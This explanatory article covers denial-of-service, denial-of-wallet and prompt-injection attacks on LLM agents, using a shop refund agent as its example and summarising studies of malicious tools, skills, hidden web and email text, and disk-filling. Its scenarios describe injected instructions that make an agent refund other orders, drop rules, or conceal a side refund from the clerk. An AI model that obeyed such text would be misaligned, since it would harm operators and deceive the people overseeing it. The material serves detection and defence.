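# Denial-of-service and instruction-override attacks on LLM agents: how to recognise and detect them

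## What an agent is and what these attacks do to it

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and continues it. An LLM agent is an LLM that uses tools in a loop. The program around the model gives it a task and a list of tools it may call, such as a web search, a database query or a payment. The model writes a tool call, the program runs it and adds the result to the text, and the cycle repeats until the model writes a final answer or something stops it. Companies use agents to write software, search the web and answer customers' questions.

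An attacker can make an agent use far more tokens, time or machine capacity than its task needs. This is called resource exhaustion, and it is the agent's version of a denial-of-service attack. In an instruction override, the attacker inserts text that replaces or adds to the agent's instructions while it works. Both attacks exploit the way the agent's loop normally handles text, so neither requires breaking into the system.

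### One refund, step by step

An online shop, for example, might run an agent on its support desk. The shop is the operator, and it wrote the agent's standing instructions (the system message), which allow refunds of up to $100 on orders less than 30 days old. It also wrote the definitions of three tools, which let the agent read an email from the support inbox, look up an order and issue a refund. The user is a clerk who asks the agent to deal with the next email, which comes from a customer whose kettle arrived cracked. This customer is a stranger to the agent, since anyone who knows the address can email the support desk.

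Everything from the clerk's request to the final answer is one run. Each pass of the loop is a step, which consists of one model call and the tool call or answer it produces. The context is all the text the model gets at a step. Models read and write text in tokens, each a short word or a piece of a longer one, and providers bill by the token. The token counts below are invented, but they follow the pattern of any small run.

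| Step | New text in the context | Who wrote it | Tokens read | What the model writes | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | System message and tool definitions (1,500); request (50) | Operator; user | 1,550 | A call to read the email | 50 |
| 2 | The email (300) | Stranger | 1,900 | A call to look up the order | 50 |
| 3 | The order record (400) | The shop's database, plus a delivery note that the customer typed | 2,350 | A call to issue the refund | 50 |
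| 4 | The payment confirmation (100) | The payment service | 2,500 | A final answer to the clerk | 150 |

The model's output also joins the context, so each step starts with 50 more tokens than the new text alone would add.

The third column matters most. By step 3, the context holds text from the operator, the clerk, the customer, the database and the model itself. Only the operator and the clerk have authority to tell the agent what to do, and the clerk has it only within limits the operator sets. The email and the tool results are untrusted content, meaning text from a source with no such authority. This includes the order record, which looks like the shop's own text because it comes from the shop's database, but has a field containing whatever the customer typed at checkout.

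Larger agents take in far more of this. *Explaining prompt injection* (Rijo, 2026) lists web pages, emails, documents, product reviews and support tickets among the things that end up in a production prompt.

### Every token costs money and time

The refund run contains 2,650 tokens of text in all, final answer included. The model reads 8,300. It keeps no memory between steps, so the program sends the whole context again each time, and the clerk's 50-token request goes through the model four times. At an assumed price of $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, the refund costs about three cents. (Providers often discount repeated text, which lowers the figure.)

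The time an agent takes depends on the same quantities. A model writes one token at a time, so an answer ten times as long takes very roughly ten times as long to write. A longer context also takes longer to process, and waiting for tools adds more time.

Now suppose something in the email keeps the agent busy. It looks up the same order over and over, or drafts forty pages where two lines would do. Each step works, and the customer may even get the refund. But the bill is higher, other customers are waiting, and these effects compound as the run gets longer.

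An attack that runs up the victim's bill rather than causing an outage is usually called denial of wallet. *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* gives the standard description. It was published by the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that ranks software risks. In it, an attacker triggers a high volume of operations to exploit the pay-per-use pricing of cloud AI services, until the costs become unsustainable for whoever provides the service. In the example, the provider is the shop, which pays for every token that a stranger's email causes its agent to read.

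Most of the denial-of-service scenarios that OWASP gives resemble older attacks, in which the attacker sends a flood of requests or a few enormous ones. An attacker can overload an agent with less effort, by sending one email of normal length that causes the agent to generate the load itself. OWASP recommends a quota on requests per sender, but this does little to stop the attack because the sender made only one request. OWASP also recommends a limit on queued and total actions, which suits this attack much better.

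### Nothing in the text enforces authority

In the shop's software, the system message, the clerk's request, the email and the order record are separate objects with known origins, but the model receives them as a single sequence of tokens. Markers in the sequence label the parts, and developers train models to give some labels more weight than others. Rijo recounts that in April 2024 OpenAI researchers proposed an "instruction hierarchy", which teaches a model to rank the developer's rules above the user's requests and both above text from third parties. This training can make a model less likely to obey the wrong text, but it can't rule that out because, as Rijo points out, the ranking is only a preference and doesn't separate the parts from each other.

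SQL, the language programs use to query databases, allows a real partition between commands and data. In an SQL injection attack, someone types a fragment of a command into a form field, a carelessly written program pastes it into a query, and the database runs the result. A parameterised query prevents this by sending the command and the value separately, so the database engine never interprets the value as a command.

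LLMs have no separate input for data. David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explained in the December 2025 blog post *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that a model only ever predicts the next token from the text so far, with no inherent distinction between data and instructions. He thought it "very possible" that nobody will ever fully mitigate prompt injection in the way that parameterised queries mitigate SQL injection. In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, the developer Simon Willison (2022) had wished for a similar remedy, an interface that would take instructions and data as separate parameters. In an April 2023 update, he called the idea extremely difficult, if not impossible, to implement on current architectures.

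That is an expert judgement, not a proof, and someone may yet find a better architecture. But no partition is available today, so it makes sense for operators to plan for the model sometimes obeying the wrong text. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, the 2026 edition of OWASP's list also advises assuming that something will eventually get past the model's instruction boundary, and constraining what the model may do and what its outputs can reach.

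David C suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a component that someone without its privileges tricks into using them on his behalf. The stranger who writes to the shop cannot call the refund tool himself, but he could trick the agent into calling it. David C therefore estimates the possible damage as the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools.

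For the refund agent, that worst case depends on where the $100 limit is set. If the payment tool rejects anything larger, the limit holds even if an attack gets the model to request more. If the limit is stated only in the system message, other text in the model's input may override it.

### Direct and indirect injection

Prompt injection, the main way to cause an override, means placing instructions in text that the model reads. It is direct if the user types the instructions, as when a clerk tries to talk the agent into refunding his own expired order. It is indirect if the instructions arrive in other content, such as an email, a web page or a delivery note, and the attacker never uses the agent's interface. David C describes a recruiter whose LLM scores CVs against a job's requirements. A candidate hides text in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview, so the recruiter gets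 the candidate's verdict instead of an assessment.

According to OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, the text can work even if people can't see it, as long as the model parses it. Rijo lists white text on a white background, comments in a page's source code and zero-width characters among the hiding places. A clerk who opens the suspicious email and sees nothing odd therefore can't conclude that it is safe.

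OWASP's definition is also very wide. It covers any prompt that alters a model's behaviour in unintended ways, and the 2026 version, according to Infosecurity Magazine's summary, explicitly includes input from legitimate users. A watcher needs a narrower definition, because ordinary emails are full of requests. The customer with the cracked kettle wants money, and the clerk set the agent the task of weighing that request. If the customer is lying about the crack and the agent pays out under the policy, the shop has suffered fraud but no override, because the agent pursued the right goal under the right rules with a false fact. An override happens when text from someone without authority changes the goal or the rules, so that the agent, for example, sets out to refund a different customer's order or stops checking dates. Some messages are borderline, such as a false claim that a manager has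 approved an exception, which is both a lie about the facts and an attempt to change the rules.

### Availability, integrity, confidentiality

Security engineers classify harms by which of three properties they damage. Availability means a system works when people need it. Integrity means its data and behaviour stay as the people in charge set them. Confidentiality means only authorised people can read what it holds.

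Resource exhaustion attacks availability, as when one email keeps the refund agent so busy that it cannot get to the others. Denial of wallet fits a little loosely here, since the agent may answer everybody on time while the bill multiplies. It still affects availability because money is one of the resources that keep the service running, and an agent that reaches its spending cap stops. Instruction override attacks integrity, as when the agent issues a refund that no one with authority wanted. Data theft attacks confidentiality, as when a customer's address and order history reach someone who should not have them.

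Each of these headings names a harm, but an override can also be a means of causing either of the other two. OWASP's *LLM04*, the entry on denial of service in the first edition of the list, includes a scenario in which an LLM tool is gathering information for a harmless query when it encounters text on a web page. The text leads the tool to make many more page requests, which drains resources. Here an override causes a loss of availability. The same technique can make an agent search for private data and put what it finds in an outgoing message.

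An enormous attachment can exhaust an agent without changing its goal, and a badly set permission can leak private data without an override. So someone who sees a run with ten times the normal cost has to ask whether an override caused it. If an override is caught early, it may not yet be clear which harm the attacker intended.

### Where the names come from

According to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), the company first reported the problem privately to OpenAI on 3 May 2022, after tests on classification tasks. Selvi (2022), in *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks*, credits that report to Jon Cefalu. The public learned of the problem in September, when the data scientist Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3 was asked to translate a sentence but followed the instructions in it instead. Willison wrote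 about the examples the next day, 12 September, and proposed the name "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection. Three days later, a recruitment startup launched a Twitter bot that replied automatically to any mention of remote work, and users soon got it to make threats and reveal its instructions.

All of these were direct attacks. In February 2023, *Not what you've signed up for*, by Kai Greshake and five co-authors, showed that an attacker could remotely reach other people's LLM applications through the content those applications retrieve. The paper classified the possible threats and demonstrated attacks on the team's own test applications and on real systems, including Microsoft's Bing Chat. The shop therefore has to worry about everyone who can send it an email, not just the clerk.

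OWASP's first Top 10 for LLM applications followed in August 2023, with prompt injection ranked first and "model denial of service" fourth. The 2025 list, published in November 2024, replaced "model denial of service" with "unbounded consumption", which OWASP (2024) said broadened the category to include resource management and unexpected costs. The new entry also covers attackers who query a model at length to clone it, which the first list treated separately as model theft. Resource exhaustion is therefore only part of the category, and an alarm labelled "unbounded consumption" might concern a drained budget or a copied model.

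| Category | 2023 list | 2025 list | 2026 list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Excessive agency (more tools, permissions or autonomy than the job needs) | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Model denial of service, later unbounded consumption | 4 | 10 | 6 |

For the newest edition of its top ten, published in August 2026, OWASP (2026) checked its experts' ranking against thousands of real incidents. Infosecurity Magazine reports that prompt injection would have missed the top ten if ranked by incident count alone. OWASP kept it first, arguing that teams work hard to defend against injection, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database. That is plausible, but the count would also be low if the attacks were rare or if operators failed to notice them.

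## How an agent's resources are exhausted

An attacker can exhaust an agent's resources in five main ways. They can make a single model call run far too long, make the agent call tools it doesn't need, enlarge the context it rereads at every step, send it false errors so that it keeps retrying, or fill the memory or disk of the machine it runs on. Several of the attacks below combine two or three of these methods.

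Researchers usually report the damage as an amplification factor, which is consumption under attack divided by consumption without it. Published factors range from under 3 to 658, but they aren't all comparable, because some teams count reasoning tokens while others count all output or all input. A factor also looks large if the normal run is very short.

### One model call that runs too long

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and they tend to write more for harder problems. Providers generally bill this reasoning as output, even if the interface hides it. Suppose the customer with the cracked kettle adds a difficult logic puzzle to his email. The model may write thousands of tokens of reasoning about the puzzle before it writes a 50-token call to look up the order, which increases both the bill and the delay.

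An attacker can exhaust an agent's resources just by writing something that the agent will read. In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) put decoy problems into untrusted material that an application processes while answering a question. The expected answer stayed the same, so a user would notice little besides the wait. Reasoning tokens rose by up to 46 times on SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions, by up to 27 and 12 times on two other question sets, and by up to 12.7 times in a first test on coding agents.

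Those are the largest increases, not typical ones, and the effect depends heavily on the model. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested a version of the attack with the decoy in the user's question. It increased GLM-4.5-Air's output from 634 tokens per query to 12,580, but increased the output of Llama-3.3-70B, which isn't a reasoning model, only from 260 to 389.

*OTora* (Li, Mu and colleagues, 2026) adapted the idea to agents that browse the web. A short text in something the agent reads leads it to open a page that the attacker controls. The page contains a hard problem and text that encourages lengthy deliberation. Because the page stays in the context, it affects every later step. A simulated shopping agent running on Llama-3.1-70B took 325 seconds instead of 30 and wrote 9.7 times as many reasoning tokens, but still made the right purchase 96% of the time. The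 researchers wanted the agent to succeed because a visible mistake may trigger a safeguard that ends the run and limits the resources used. Their plain-language summary points out that a shopping agent that needs several minutes to put an item in a cart is effectively broken, even if it buys the right item.

The attack fails if the agent never opens the page. When the researchers had full access to the model's internals, they could find text that made the agent open it in 89% to 95% of cases. With outside access only, the rate was 39% to 58% on GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash, both long out of date. *OTora* is therefore better evidence of what a hostile page can do to an agent than of how often an outside attacker could get a current agent to visit one.

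The attacker may also be an ordinary user. In *ThinkTrap*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) attacked model services with no agent involved. They automated the search for short prompts that produce very long answers, guided only by the length of the answers. On eight models, with answers capped at 4,096 tokens, the search drew longer output than four earlier methods, except on Llama 3.2 when the search budget was very small. In the slides for their February 2026 conference talk, they estimated that finding such a prompt costs roughly $0.10 to $0.50. They also sent five to ten of these prompts a minute to their own server, which had 16 AI chips. Throughput fell to about 1% of normal, and some processes crashed when the chips ran out of memory.

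That result matters most to operators who run their own model. Luo, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomy Comes with Costs*, argue that large model providers isolate customers well enough that one overloaded agent is unlikely to slow down other customers' agents. An operator who rents a model from such a provider still pays for the tokens.

In the records, such a run has the usual number of steps, but at least one step takes far longer and produces far more output than it normally does. The final answer is often correct.

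### Chains of needless tool calls

Operators often cap the output of a single model call, but an agent makes a new call at every step, and the cap applies to each call separately. A run of n calls can therefore produce up to n times the cap. Zhou and colleagues set the cap at 16,384 tokens, so six calls could produce up to 98,304. Under their attack, the models averaged between 57,000 and 90,000 tokens per query.

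In a test by Zhou and colleagues, the attacker owns a tool. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard under which a separate server supplies a tool's description and its replies. The researchers changed only this text in ordinary tool servers. Each altered server withheld its result until the agent had called it several times, with a long stretch of filler required in every call. If the agent shortened the filler, the server returned an instruction to correct the call and send it again. After the last round, the agent received the genuine result and could answer the user correctly.

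In the shop, the attacker might be an outside vendor that supplies the order lookup. The clerk would see the correct refund go through, but later than usual.

The researchers ran the attack on six open models, with 261 queries from a tool-use benchmark called ToolBench and 203 from another called BFCL. These are the ToolBench results:

| Model | Output tokens per query, normally | Under attack | Factor | Attack took hold and answer was right | Throughput lost by other work on the server |
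|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 260 | 81,830 | 315 | 96% | 53% |
| Qwen-3-32B | 638 | 65,273 | 102 | 81% | 61% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 634 | 63,694 | 100 | 83% | 38% |
| Mistral Large | 127 | 61,354 | 483 | 81% | 41% |
| Llama-DeepSeek-70B | 197 | 65,546 | 333 | 79% | 45% |
| Seed-32B | 1,298 | 85,037 | 66 | 84% | 65% |

The highest factor in the study, 658 for Mistral Large on BFCL, is misleading because the model's normal answers averaged only 87 tokens. It consumed fewer tokens under attack than any other model in that test. The totals under attack vary much less than the factors, because the attacker sets the number of rounds and how much filler each one needs.

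The attack also slowed the server for other users. While a model works, the server keeps the model's processed context in GPU memory. Peak use of the space set aside for this rose from typically under 1% to between 35% and 74%. Throughput fell by about half on average, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to this crowding. Energy use rose by a factor of 100 to 560.

The attack works even without the automated search used to refine the wording of the altered servers. A hand-written version still averaged 71,032 tokens on Llama-3.3-70B, though it succeeded less reliably on most models. Text filters and safety judges rarely flagged the optimised version, and session-wide caps limited resource use but didn't stop the attack.

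These numbers come from a simulator. The researchers modified an existing agent framework, replaced live tool data with fixed placeholder values and chose only tasks that need one tool. They counted only queries for which the agent would have called the tool anyway. The results therefore apply to cases where the operator has already connected a hostile tool. A production agent with many tools might behave differently.

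People other than a tool's owner can also cause needless calls. In the OWASP scenario from the previous section, the text of a web page was enough to set off a string of page requests. *Breaking Agents* (Boyang Zhang and co-authors, 2025), which Zhou and colleagues also cite, describes hostile inputs that drove agents into repetitive or irrelevant actions. Those runs often failed at the task, so somebody would probably have complained. Users are less likely to complain about a hostile tool that eventually delivers the right answer, but the operator can still see in the record that the agent called the same tool many times, with long arguments, and that most of its output went into those calls rather than the answer.

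### Context that grows at every step

As in the refund run, the model rereads the whole context at every step, so it reads far more text than the run contains. The difference is much larger in longer runs.

Suppose a run starts with a context of c tokens, and each step adds d more, counting both the model's tool call and the result. The model reads c tokens at step 1, c + d at step 2, and c + (k − 1)d at step k. Over n steps, the starting context contributes nc. The additions contribute d × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + (n − 1)), and that sum equals n(n − 1)/2. So the total input is:

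nc + dn(n − 1)/2

The table below uses c = 4,000, d = 1,000 and the price assumed earlier of $3 per million tokens. The last column adds prompt caching, in which the provider keeps its processing of the context from one step to the next and charges less for text it has already processed. Such text is assumed to cost a tenth of the normal price.

| Steps | Context at the last step | Total tokens read | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
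|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13,000 | 85,000 | $0.26 | $0.06 |
| 30 | 33,000 | 555,000 | $1.67 | $0.26 |
| 100 | 103,000 | 5,350,000 | $16.05 | $1.88 |

Without caching, tripling the number of steps multiplies the cost by 6.5, and taking ten times as many steps multiplies it by 63. From the tenth step onwards, the model has used more tokens in total rereading what the run added than rereading the original context. An attacker can therefore do a lot of damage by adding a few dozen steps that each look harmless.

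An attacker can also increase token use without adding steps. If a tool returns 50,000 tokens at step 2 of the ten-step run, the model reads them at each of the eight remaining steps, which adds 400,000 tokens to the original 85,000. The same result at step 9 would add only 50,000, so a large result adds more tokens the earlier it arrives. The attacker could own the tool or have written a long page or document that it fetches. *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) lists persistent context growth and large tool outputs among the main ways to exhaust an agent's resources.

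Caching reduces the price of rereading, but the cost still grows faster than the number of steps. In the table, going from 10 steps to 100 multiplies the cost by 31 instead of 63. Caching doesn't reduce the output tokens, the time spent waiting for tools or the space the text takes up in the model's context window, which is the most text it can handle at once. The discount covers only the unchanged beginning of the context, so if an agent rewrites its history, everything after the change is billed at full price.

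### What happens in a deployed agent

In *Clawdrain*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) moved the attack of Zhou and colleagues from a simulator to OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. People extend OpenClaw by installing "skills", packages of written instructions and scripts. The team installed a malicious skill in their own copy that puts the agent through several rounds of fake verification before giving the correct result. Since many real services also require several rounds, the researchers argue that the model cannot recognise the procedure as illegitimate from its structure.

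The skill, tested at three strengths on Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, increased input tokens by between 2.7 and 16.4 times over a comparable ordinary request. At list prices, the cost of a request rose from about 2 cents to 29 cents on Gemini, and from 19 cents to $1.01 on Claude. Those costs don't include any caching discount, so they're upper limits.

The models behaved differently than they had in the simulator. At full strength, the skill demanded at least 10,000 numbers of filler over five rounds, but Gemini wrote only 1,273 tokens in total. It began typing the filler, then switched to a short script that generated it. DeepSeek used a script almost from the start. An agent with a command line can avoid writing most of the output tokens that dominated usage in the simulated attack, but it still has to go through the rounds and reread its growing history each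 time. A deployed agent also starts from a much larger context, because OpenClaw includes the instructions for every enabled skill in every call. Ordinary requests therefore already use many tokens, so the attack increases token use by a smaller factor.

With the attack at full strength, Claude read 310,394 tokens and never returned the expected result. Its context filled up, and the agent compacted it, replacing the history with something shorter. Compaction keeps the context from growing without limit, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent can finish its work. An operator who looks only for runs with high token use and correct answers would have missed this one.

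Monitoring only uncached input also misses most of the growth. In the full-strength runs, between 91% and 95% of the input came from the cache. Total input grew to 2.9 times its original level on DeepSeek and 5.1 times on Claude, while uncached input grew to only about 1.5 and 1.6 times its original level. On Claude, the uncached count therefore shows less than a fifth of the percentage increase in total input.

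The attack may also be hard to notice on screen. In one Gemini run, it took nine extra model calls, six extra tool calls and 56 seconds. A chat window may show the extra calls, but a terminal that shows only progress messages can hide them, and no one may be watching a scheduled run at night. In all of these cases, the logs and usage records still contain the activity.

The published attacks differ in so many ways that it helps to put them next to each other:

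| Attack | Attacker | Tested on | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ThinkTrap* | User | Model services and a private server | Server throughput | Down to about 1% |
| *OverThink* | Author of text the application reads | Question answering, some coding agents | Reasoning tokens | Up to 46 times |
| *OTora* | Author of a web page | Simulated shopping, email and computer-use agents | Visible reasoning tokens | 5 to 11 times |
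| *Beyond Max Tokens* | Owner of a tool | Simulated agent | Output tokens | 66 to 658 times |
| *Clawdrain* | Publisher of a skill | Deployed agent | Input tokens | 2.7 to 16.4 times |

*Clawdrain* is the most relevant study for an operator estimating what an attack would add to the bill, because the researchers tested a complete agent with commercial models, though they covered only one framework with its default settings. The largest output factor was 15.6, far below any in the simulator. The two teams used different tasks and amounts of filler, so the gap doesn't measure how much the simulator overestimates the effect.

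### Loops that false errors cause

A useful agent recovers from errors, so if the payment service returns a timeout error, the refund agent should usually try again. An attacker who controls the error message can report a failure that never happened. The agent retries, gets another failure, and may continue until something outside the model stops it. The attacker is most likely the owner of a tool, but anyone whose text ends up in an error message could do the same.

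Each retry adds a step, and the failed attempts stay in the context. With the same c and d as before, a five-step run reads 30,000 tokens. If the agent retries 20 times, the run has 25 steps and reads 400,000 tokens, about 13 times as many. The retries make no progress on the task, so even a short task can use this many tokens.

False errors could also do damage beyond raising the agent's running costs. If a payment to a customer goes through but the service reports that it failed, a retry may pay the customer twice.

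There is less evidence for error-induced loops than for the other mechanisms. Chen and colleagues name them as one way attackers amplify token use. Zhou's tool servers and the *Clawdrain* skill both send a correction request when the agent shortens the filler, and the agent has to repeat the round. But Dong and colleagues measured only the combined effect of their attack, not how much each part contributed. In the two successful runs they analysed in detail, the agent made no repairs. The false errors either served as a threat that kept the filler long or went unused, and the token use came from the rounds themselves.

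An operator would see the agent repeat the same call with nearly the same arguments and get an error each time. A genuine outage looks the same, so to tell it from an attack, the operator would have to find out whether the service really failed, for example by checking the payment provider's own records.

### Filling the host's memory or disk

An attacker can also fill the machine the agent runs on with downloads, history or temporary data while the token count looks normal. Luo and colleagues examined 20 widely used open-source agents for this problem and found 36 previously unknown flaws in 16 of them. By the time of publication, 15 of the flaws had entries in CVE, the public register of software vulnerabilities.

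Their attacker is a user who sends requests through the agent's public web interface. What he has to do depends on how long the agent keeps the data:

- Some data lasts for one turn, meaning one request and its reply. The attacker has to exhaust the machine with a single request. One agent with over 80,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub loaded every web address in a request into memory, even when the addresses were identical, so a user could ask for the same huge file a thousand times.
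- Some data lasts for a session, and the attacker can build it up over many turns. Another popular agent kept every tool result in memory until the session ended. By default it sent none of this history to the model, so the limit on the model's context never came into play, and the memory could fill up without the rereading costs described above.
- Some data stays for good. The attacker can come back in as many sessions as he likes, and closing a session frees nothing.

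In the researchers' main example, an agent downloads files for jobs such as literature reviews and never deletes them. Its developers limited each session to about ten turns and each download to 30 seconds, which in practice allowed a file of roughly 300 MB. An attacker can still fill the disk by requesting one file per session over many sessions. Filling an empty 10 GB disk takes about 34 downloads. Every request is within the limits, and none contains anything that looks malicious.

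Developers tend to keep all such data because they can't predict which file or result the agent will need later. In the five best-known agents, 38% of the places in the code that store data permanently were in tools that download files. The rest mostly stored logs for the developers.

Luo and colleagues built AgentDoS, a testing tool, to find the flaws. It first analyses an agent's source code to find operations that write to disk or add to memory, and works out when the agent releases the data. It then drops operations that a user can't influence or that already have a size limit. This left 2,025 candidates in the 20 agents. About 77% involved data that lasts one turn, 14% data that lasts a session and 9% data that the agent never releases.

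AgentDoS then tests the candidates on a running copy of the agent. A language model writes a request that should reach the operation, such as one to download something. The tool sends the request, records which code ran and how much memory or disk it used, and has the model rewrite the most promising requests to use more. For data that lasts one turn, the tool measures peak use during the request. For longer-lived data, it measures what remains afterwards, and it continues in the same session or opens new ones depending on how long the data lasts. It reports a flaw when the agent stops responding.

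The researchers confirmed all 36 of AgentDoS's reports by hand, so it raised no false alarms here. AgentFuzz, an earlier tool built for a different class of flaw, found three of the 36. The claim that AgentDoS catches 94.7% of flaws has weaker support, because it is based on only the 36 flaws that AgentDoS found and two that it missed. The researchers found those two by manually checking 5% of the places that AgentDoS hadn't flagged. If the other 95% are similar, AgentDoS missed about 40 flaws, more than it found. Two cases are too few for a good estimate, but an agent in which AgentDoS finds nothing could still have a flaw of this kind.

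The test machines were also small. The researchers gave each agent the minimum hardware its developers specified, or 4 GB of memory and 10 GB of disk if they specified none. A bigger machine takes longer to fill, but data that the agent never deletes will still fill it eventually.

AutoGPT, one of the agents with a disk flaw, now limits each download to 100 MB and each working folder to 1 GB, and deletes the folder when the task is done. The deletion matters as much as the limits, since the literature-review agent had limits too. However, an agent that really needs to read a hundred papers may hit tight limits.

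An operator would see disk or memory use that rises with each session and doesn't come back down. Luo and colleagues point out that an attacker can fill the machine almost to its limit and leave, so that another user's ordinary request then causes the crash. If the clerk's refund brings down the shop's agent, the cause may lie in sessions that ended hours or days earlier.

### Runaway bills in practice

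Researchers ran the attacks in this section as tests, but agents also overrun their budgets in ordinary use. *Persistent Billable State* (2026), a paper on denial of wallet in tool-calling agents, cites Sajjad Khan's catalogue of 63 such incidents.

The 63 incidents were not necessarily attacks. A faulty tool can keep returning errors, and a badly written instruction can make an agent repeat the same steps. Both can increase the context and the bill as much as a malicious tool would. The incidents are a reason to set limits whether or not anyone is attacking. But a large bill alone doesn't show intent, so an operator also needs to know which text or tool reply started the extra work and who wrote it.

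## How an agent's instructions are overridden mid-conversation

To override an agent's instructions, an attacker must get text into the model's context during a run. The route matters for monitoring because it affects how long the text keeps working and who might notice it.

### Where the text comes in

The kettle email and the delivery note in the order record both reach the refund agent as tool results. Text that arrives this way normally stays in the context until the run ends, and the next run starts without it. If the agent compacts its history during the run, the text may disappear, but the instruction can survive in the summary, reworded by the agent.

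The user sees the agent's final answer and perhaps a list of tool calls. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, argue that such lists are too long and complex for people to check effectively, so an attack stays hidden in practice if the final answer shows no sign of it. In one of their test scenarios, a user asks an assistant to look for urgent emails. A marketing email in the inbox contains an instruction to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If the attack works, the user gets an ordinary-looking summary and misses the deadline.

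Web pages and files also reach the model through tools, but they remain after the run ends. A hostile page can affect every agent that reads it until someone changes the page, and a comment in a code repository can affect a coding agent each time it opens the file. People who look at the page may see nothing wrong. *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a scam advertisement for "military glasses" with 24 separate injection attempts in its code. Some used invisible or off-screen text. Another used a script that assembled the text after the page had loaded, so a scanner that read only the original code would miss it.

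*An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* describes a laboratory test at the security company Forcepoint, in which Gibney hid instructions in an email and sent it through an unprotected summariser. The instructions took over the summariser in every run. The test covered only that one summariser, so it shows that this attack can work but not how often it would work against a protected agent.

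Stored memory can make the effect last much longer. Some agents save notes for later runs, such as a user's preferences or facts about a customer. If hostile text gets the agent to save a note, the note stays until someone deletes it, and a later run can go wrong even if every email and page it reads is harmless. Suppose a hostile email gets the shop's agent to record that a certain customer is exempt from the 30-day limit. The clerk who handles that customer's next request may never have seen the email, and won't see the note unless the software shows which notes the agent used.

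In larger systems, agents also send messages to each other. The shop might use one agent to sort the inbox and another to issue refunds. If the sorting agent copies an instruction from an email into its summary, the refund agent receives it as part of the sorting agent's message, with no sign that a stranger wrote it. The clerk probably reads none of these messages. The instruction lasts until the refund agent's run ends, or longer if that agent passes it on. Dziemian and colleagues cite earlier work on injections that spread through networks of agents like computer worms.

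A user can also shift the agent's role himself over several turns. A clerk who wants to refund his own expired order might first ask about the refund policy, then about how a supervisor handles exceptions, and then ask the agent to answer as the supervisor. No single request has to break a rule. The agent's replies stay in the context, so each new request looks like a continuation of what the agent has already written. The shift can last as long as the conversation does. The user sees everything because he is the attacker, but the operator may not notice the shift.

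There is much more evidence about some of these routes than others. Dziemian and colleagues tested injections in tool results, emails, files and web pages, but gave the agent only one turn to respond, so their results don't measure attacks through stored notes or attacks that build up over a conversation.

### What an override changes

An override can replace the agent's goal, add a side task, remove a rule, or make the agent stop or refuse. The first two are easy to confuse, so we follow both through the refund run.

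Suppose the customer with the kettle is dishonest and puts a passage in white text below his complaint. To replace the agent's goal, he formats the passage like a new request from the clerk, says the complaint is already settled, and names an accomplice's order as the one to refund. To add a side task instead, he leaves the complaint as it is, presents a refund on a second order as a routine part of closing the case, and asks the agent not to mention that refund in its answer.

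With a hidden passage of 100 tokens and the same sizes and prices as before, the runs look like this if the agent obeys:

| Step | Ordinary run | Goal replaced | Side task added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the email | Read the email | Read the email |
| 2 | Look up the kettle order | Look up the accomplice's order | Look up the kettle order |
| 3 | Refund the kettle | Refund the accomplice | Refund the kettle |
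| 4 | Report to the clerk | Report to the clerk | Look up the second order |
| 5 | | | Refund the second order |
| 6 | | | Report only the kettle refund |
| Tokens read | 8,300 | 8,600 | 14,850 |
| Cost | 2.9 cents | 3.0 cents | 5.1 cents |

The clerk has a fair chance of catching the replaced goal, since the kettle order never comes up in the run and the answer may name an order he doesn't recognise. The side task is harder to notice because he gets a correct report on the job he asked for. A $100 limit in the payment tool doesn't help if it applies to each refund separately. The cost wouldn't attract attention either, since handling an honest customer's message about two orders would cost about the same.

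When an override drops a rule, the agent's goal stays the same. The hidden passage might be disguised as a policy update that suspends the 30-day limit, and the agent would then refund a 90-day-old order in the usual four steps. Someone would have to compare the order date with the real policy to find the problem. The scam page that Unit 42 found is a real-world attempt at this. Its hidden text was addressed to AI systems that review ads and stated that a compliance team had already validated the ad.

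Text that tells the agent to stop or refuse is also a denial-of-service attack, but unlike those in the previous section, it usually reduces consumption. The refund agent might read the email, write two sentences about why it can't help, and finish for about a cent. An operator who looks only for expensive runs would miss the attack.

### Why models obey

The kettle email reaches the model labelled as a tool result, so the model should ignore a sentence in it that reads like an order from the clerk.

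*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models identify the source of a text mostly by how it sounds. They process text that sounds like the user much as they would process the user's own words, whatever its label. The paper calls this role confusion.

They measured it with classifiers they call role probes. They put the same passages of ordinary web text under each of five labels: system, user, tool, the model's reasoning and the model's answer. They then recorded the model's internal activity at each token and trained a simple classifier to predict the label from that activity. Since the passages were the same under every label, the classifier could learn only the effect of the label. On new text, it estimates the probability that the model represents a token as, say, the user's.

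The team then took 200 real conversations and moved the users' messages under the tool label. If the probabilities depended only on the label, the probability for "user" should have dropped to nearly zero. On the four open models they tested, it stayed between 76% and 88% on average, and the probability for "tool" never passed 20%.

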